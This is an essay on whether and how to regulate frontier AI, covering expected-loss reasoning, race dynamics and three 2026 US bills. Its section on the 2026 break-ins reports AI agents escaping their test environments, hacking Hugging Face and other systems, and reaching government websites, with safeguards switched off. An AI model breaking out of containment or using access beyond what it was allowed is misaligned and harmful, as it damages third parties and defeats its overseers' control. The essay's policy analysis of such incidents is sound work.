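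This is a strong objection to any rule that requires near-perfection, but it is weaker against rules aimed at preventing catastrophes. Car crashes happen one at a time, so officials can count them and change course, whereas a single disaster with a frontier model might do its damage before anyone could react. Customers also keep the older model while they wait, so they lose only the improvement.

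Officials may also not know enough to regulate well. Khan found this problem in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, whose most important requirements depend on evaluation methods and other tools that do not exist yet. Staffing is another worry. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July version of the bill sets up its regulator in one line of the definitions section and then gives it a long list of rules to write. A regulator that can't judge a model may either refuse everything to protect itself or approve everything because it relies on what the company tells it.

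If nobody can measure how dangerous a model is, its developer can't know that it is safe. The lack of good tests is therefore a reason to doubt both a regulator's refusal to allow a model and a company's assurance that it is safe. It also counts against writing detailed technical standards into law now. Rules that produce information, such as duties to test models, report incidents and open records to outside experts, take less knowledge to write and would help officials learn more. Governments already have some expertise, since British and American government testers assess frontier models.

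*Laws of Fear* (2005), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues against strong precaution on the grounds that it forbids every option, including inaction, because every option carries risks. If a developer releases a model that finds software flaws, criminals may use it to attack hospitals. If the developer holds it back, hospitals can't use it to fix their own flaws, and criminals may attack them with some other model. A regulator that blocks anything not proven safe would have to block both choices, which is impossible. In practice, people apply precaution to whichever risk they notice, usually the new one.

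Supporters can concede this and still defend a narrower rule. Sunstein himself accepted that governments should take special care when the worst outcome is catastrophic and they can't estimate its probability. Lawmakers then have to say which harms count as catastrophic. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

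### A small expected-loss calculation

Both sides' arguments about cost can be put into one formula. A review before release is worth its cost if

**p × d × L > C**

where *p* is the probability that the model would cause a catastrophe if nobody reviewed it, *d* is the share of such catastrophes that the review would prevent, *L* is the loss from a catastrophe and *C* is the cost of the review.

Suppose a new model is worth $60 billion a year more to its users than the one it replaces. A review that delays it by a month costs them $5 billion. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost $500 billion and that the review would prevent half of such catastrophes.

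| Probability of catastrophe without review | Expected loss the review avoids | Cost of the review | Is it worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.25 billion | $5 billion | No |
| 1% | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | No |
| 2% | $5 billion | $5 billion | Break-even |
| 5% | $12.5 billion | $5 billion | Yes |

Two people who agree on every other number will disagree about the review if one puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 5%. Neither can prove the other wrong, because no such catastrophe has happened. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. That opinion concerns AI over the long run, so it is of little use in estimating the risk from any one model.

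A government that doesn't know whom to believe could average the estimates. If it thinks 0.1% and 5% are equally credible, the average is 2.55%, and the review is worth doing because it avoids $6.4 billion of expected loss. The average is well above the break-even point because the higher estimate accounts for nearly all of it. This is roughly the logic of weak precaution, in which a credible warning counts even if it is probably wrong.

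False alarms weaken the case for review. If the tests wrongly hold back one safe model in ten for another six months, the average cost rises by about $3 billion and the break-even probability rises to about 3.2%, so the review is no longer worth it at 2.55%. Better or quicker tests lower the break-even probability. If officials ran a quick test on every model and kept the month-long review for models that did badly on it, they could be as cautious at much lower cost.

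The formula stops being useful when the loss has no limit. If *L* is human extinction, almost any probability above zero seems to justify almost any rule. But an opponent can use the same argument against a rule by claiming a tiny chance that delay will deprive humanity of a cure for ageing or lead to a war with China. Claims about enormous stakes therefore need some evidence that the probability is more than a guess.

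### The race argument, premise by premise

The race argument adds a cost that the calculation left out, the danger that a rival takes the lead while a country is being careful. It needs four premises to work:

1. The rules would slow the country's own developers.
2. The rival would not slow down too.
3. The delay would be long enough for the rival to overtake.
4. Being overtaken would be worse than the harm the rules prevent.

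**Whether rules slow developers** depends on the kind of rule, since a review before release mostly delays sales, not research. Unclear policy can also help a rival. In August 2026 five Democratic senators told the administration that its unpredictable decisions about American models would push customers towards Chinese ones (Gioino 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET thought the bigger attraction was that Chinese models are cheap and easy to adapt, but he agreed that unpredictability made things worse. If the senators are right, a clear law could leave the United States in a stronger position than private requests from officials do.

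**China, a rival in AI, has rules of its own.** In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) report that Chinese authorities recognise AI incidents as a possible source of catastrophe, and that their regulations require assessments before deployment and reports of incidents. However, much of that assessment concerns what chatbots say about politics, and Zhang and colleagues call preparation for emergencies underdeveloped. It would therefore be wrong to assume that China's rules slow the most dangerous kinds of research.

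Both sides usually understate how much the length of a delay matters. By most measurements, the American lead over China is four to eight months. A 30-day review of every American model would shorten the lead in released models once, by a month, and American developers could keep using their newest models internally during the review. A two-year ban on training larger models would eliminate the whole lead. The argument that precautionary rules would let China catch up is therefore strong against long unilateral pauses but weak against short reviews, unless the reviews keep getting longer.

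Being overtaken is clearly worse if the main danger is what a hostile government would do with better AI, such as hacking power grids or designing weapons, but not clearly worse if the main danger is that developers in either country lose control of their models. Many people in the industry worry about both. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) starts with the strategic value of leading in AI, then lists cyberattacks, biological misuse and signs that AI is speeding up its own development. A lead is useful against these dangers because it gives the leader time to do more testing without falling behind, so a country that uses none of that time gains no safety from being ahead.

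The argument also assumes that the rivals can't agree to slow down together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The tools are the hard part, since each country would need to check that the other's data centres were complying. The statement is evidence that many people at AI companies would like a way out of the race, but it doesn't show that Beijing would accept one.

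### A model of teams that cut corners

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used game theory to study how competition affects safety. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety. The fastest team wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals the team's safety level.

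A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. If *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins safely, and if *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two racing teams know each other's capability, which is 2.0 for the leader and 1.8 for the rival, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses full safety, its speed (capability minus safety) is 2.0 − 1 = 1.0. The rival can then win with a safety level just under 0.8. Winning that way is worth almost 0.8 to it, while losing to a safe leader is worth only 0.5, so it chooses the lower safety level. The leader expects this and lowers its own safety to 0.4, where the rival no longer has a reason to undercut it. The leader's speed is then 1.6, so the rival would have to go below 0.2 to win, and losing is also worth 0.5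 × 0.4 = 0.2. The leader wins, but its safety level of 0.4 leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

With two teams, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that safety level.

| Leader's lead in capability | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
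| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The table offers some support for export controls, because a longer lead makes the winner safer. But hostility makes the winner less safe, and measures that lengthen a lead may also increase hostility.

The model can also be used to test the claim that a country shouldn't regulate alone. In the earlier case, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader would win without a disaster if a law made both teams choose full safety. If the law bound only the leader, the rival would win with a safety level of just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to about 20%. The leader would value that outcome at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the same as racing without a law. With enmity of 1, it would value the rival's victory at nothing and prefer to race, despite an 80% chance of disaster. The race argument against acting alone therefore depends heavily on how bad a rival's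 victory would be compared with a catastrophe, which politicians rarely specify.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. The second result is a problem for people who want countries to publish their progress. However, it concerns only information about capability, and inspections showing that a rival was keeping its safety promises would work differently.

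The results depend on strong assumptions. One is that a single team wins everything, whereas in 2026 several companies release comparable models within months of each other. The others are that teams can't make agreements or change how they feel about each other, that a disaster is equally bad for everybody, and that each added unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. Businesses would dispute the last assumption, because customers also pay for reliability. Jensen Huang said at the White House in September 2026 that trust and innovation "are not in conflict". That is probably true of ordinary faults, which customers notice, and less true of rare catastrophes.

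Later critics objected to the race framing itself. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it encourages corner-cutting and makes cooperation harder. They added that winning would bring its own risks, such as a concentration of power. In 2022 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, questioned whether the situation resembles an arms race at all. In a classic arms race, each side is better off with more weapons whatever the other does. But if the technology is likely to destroy whoever builds it, a country may be better off not building it even when its rival does. Her point is persuasive only to someone who believes the risk is high, so the argument about races also depends on the probability *p*.

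### The break-ins of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems, but it didn't yet know who. On 21 July OpenAI announced that it was responsible and said that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during an evaluation, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Reuters later reported that the AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company.

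More cases came to light in September. AFP reports that OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had tried to access an Australian government site, and later that they had accessed the websites of three US federal agencies. On 28 September the company cancelled the release of its latest model. Basu, citing the New York Times, writes that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins began.

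Supporters of binding rules think the incidents prove that such rules are needed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders that advanced AI clearly poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" (ARI, 2026). They complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and asked for mandatory safety standards and independent audits. Elsewhere ARI argues that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but that people who might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write them.

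The White House answered with the voluntary accord of 29 September. In this reading, the industry found a problem, admitted it and agreed on a remedy faster than Congress could have passed a law. The president's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Supporters of light regulation can add that OpenAI cancelled a release although no law required it to, and that breaking into computers is already a crime.

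The evidence partly supports both readings. The agents escaped environments that were supposed to contain them, a danger many people had treated as hypothetical, and the first public disclosure came from the victim. But the known damage seems to be far below the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in also happened in a test with safeguards off, so it is weak evidence about how a finished product would behave. It is better evidence about developers' precautions, because a company that switches off a model's safeguards has to rely on its other barriers.

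The incidents also weaken the claim that evidence always comes too late, since this time a warning came before a disaster. But the warning helps only if someone acts on it, and a more capable agent might cause a disaster without an earlier warning. Since the Hugging Face agent broke out during an evaluation, a licence that developers need only before release would not have prevented the breakout. Rules would have had to cover testing and internal use, the point on which two of the three main bills in Congress differ most.

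### Three proposals in Congress

In 2023 OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the federal government later turned against regulation. The break-ins revived interest in it, and within days of OpenAI's admission, members of Congress introduced several bills, including one from Senator Mark Warner on testing models before deployment. By December three proposals stood out, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models.

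| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Before release | No approval and no binding federal safety standards | Federal approval | Government tests against federal safety standards |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
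| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | The regulator could require them |
| Stage in early December 2026 | July version in committee; revised version released | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft released 2 December |

**The FRONTIER Act** is the least strict, and closest to weak precaution. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers in the July version. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and tell the regulator about critical incidents, including a loss of control. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. If its revenue exceeds $5 billion and its spending exceeds $10 billion, it must let an independent organisation assess it continuously.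 Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of that version, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the bill was aimed at "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models.

Those assessors would ask whether a developer has reduced the catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, which is close to the expected-loss formula. If they found an imminent danger, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, so the burden of proof would stay with the government. A company that defied an order could be fined $10 million a day. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July text, calls it "a visibility bill at heart".

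The MONITOR Act would take a strongly precautionary approach by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, point out that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls de facto licensing. A law would at least set out the requirement publicly. Its weakness, which Khan identified, is that officials would have to approve or refuse models before anyone has agreed how to measure the most serious risks.

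**The SAFE AI Act** goes furthest. Government evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally as well as before release, so of the three bills it responds most directly to the break-ins. The regulator could make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs defended the bill by arguing that "no industry gets to police itself", and Maloy said companies should show they have "done their homework".

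The race argument is also strongest against limits on the pace of research, because they would slow development itself and would not bind China. Supporters complain that most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately. A developer that releases a major model every six months would release three in that time.

All three leave stronger state laws in place, which is a change for the FRONTIER Act. Its July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models. That version had three Republican sponsors, including Jay Obernolte, and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte isn't a formal sponsor of the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. Dropping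 the pre-emption of state laws may have lost the bill Republican support, since many Republicans' main aim for a federal law is a single national standard.

Committee approval would not guarantee a vote either. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that haven't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each house.
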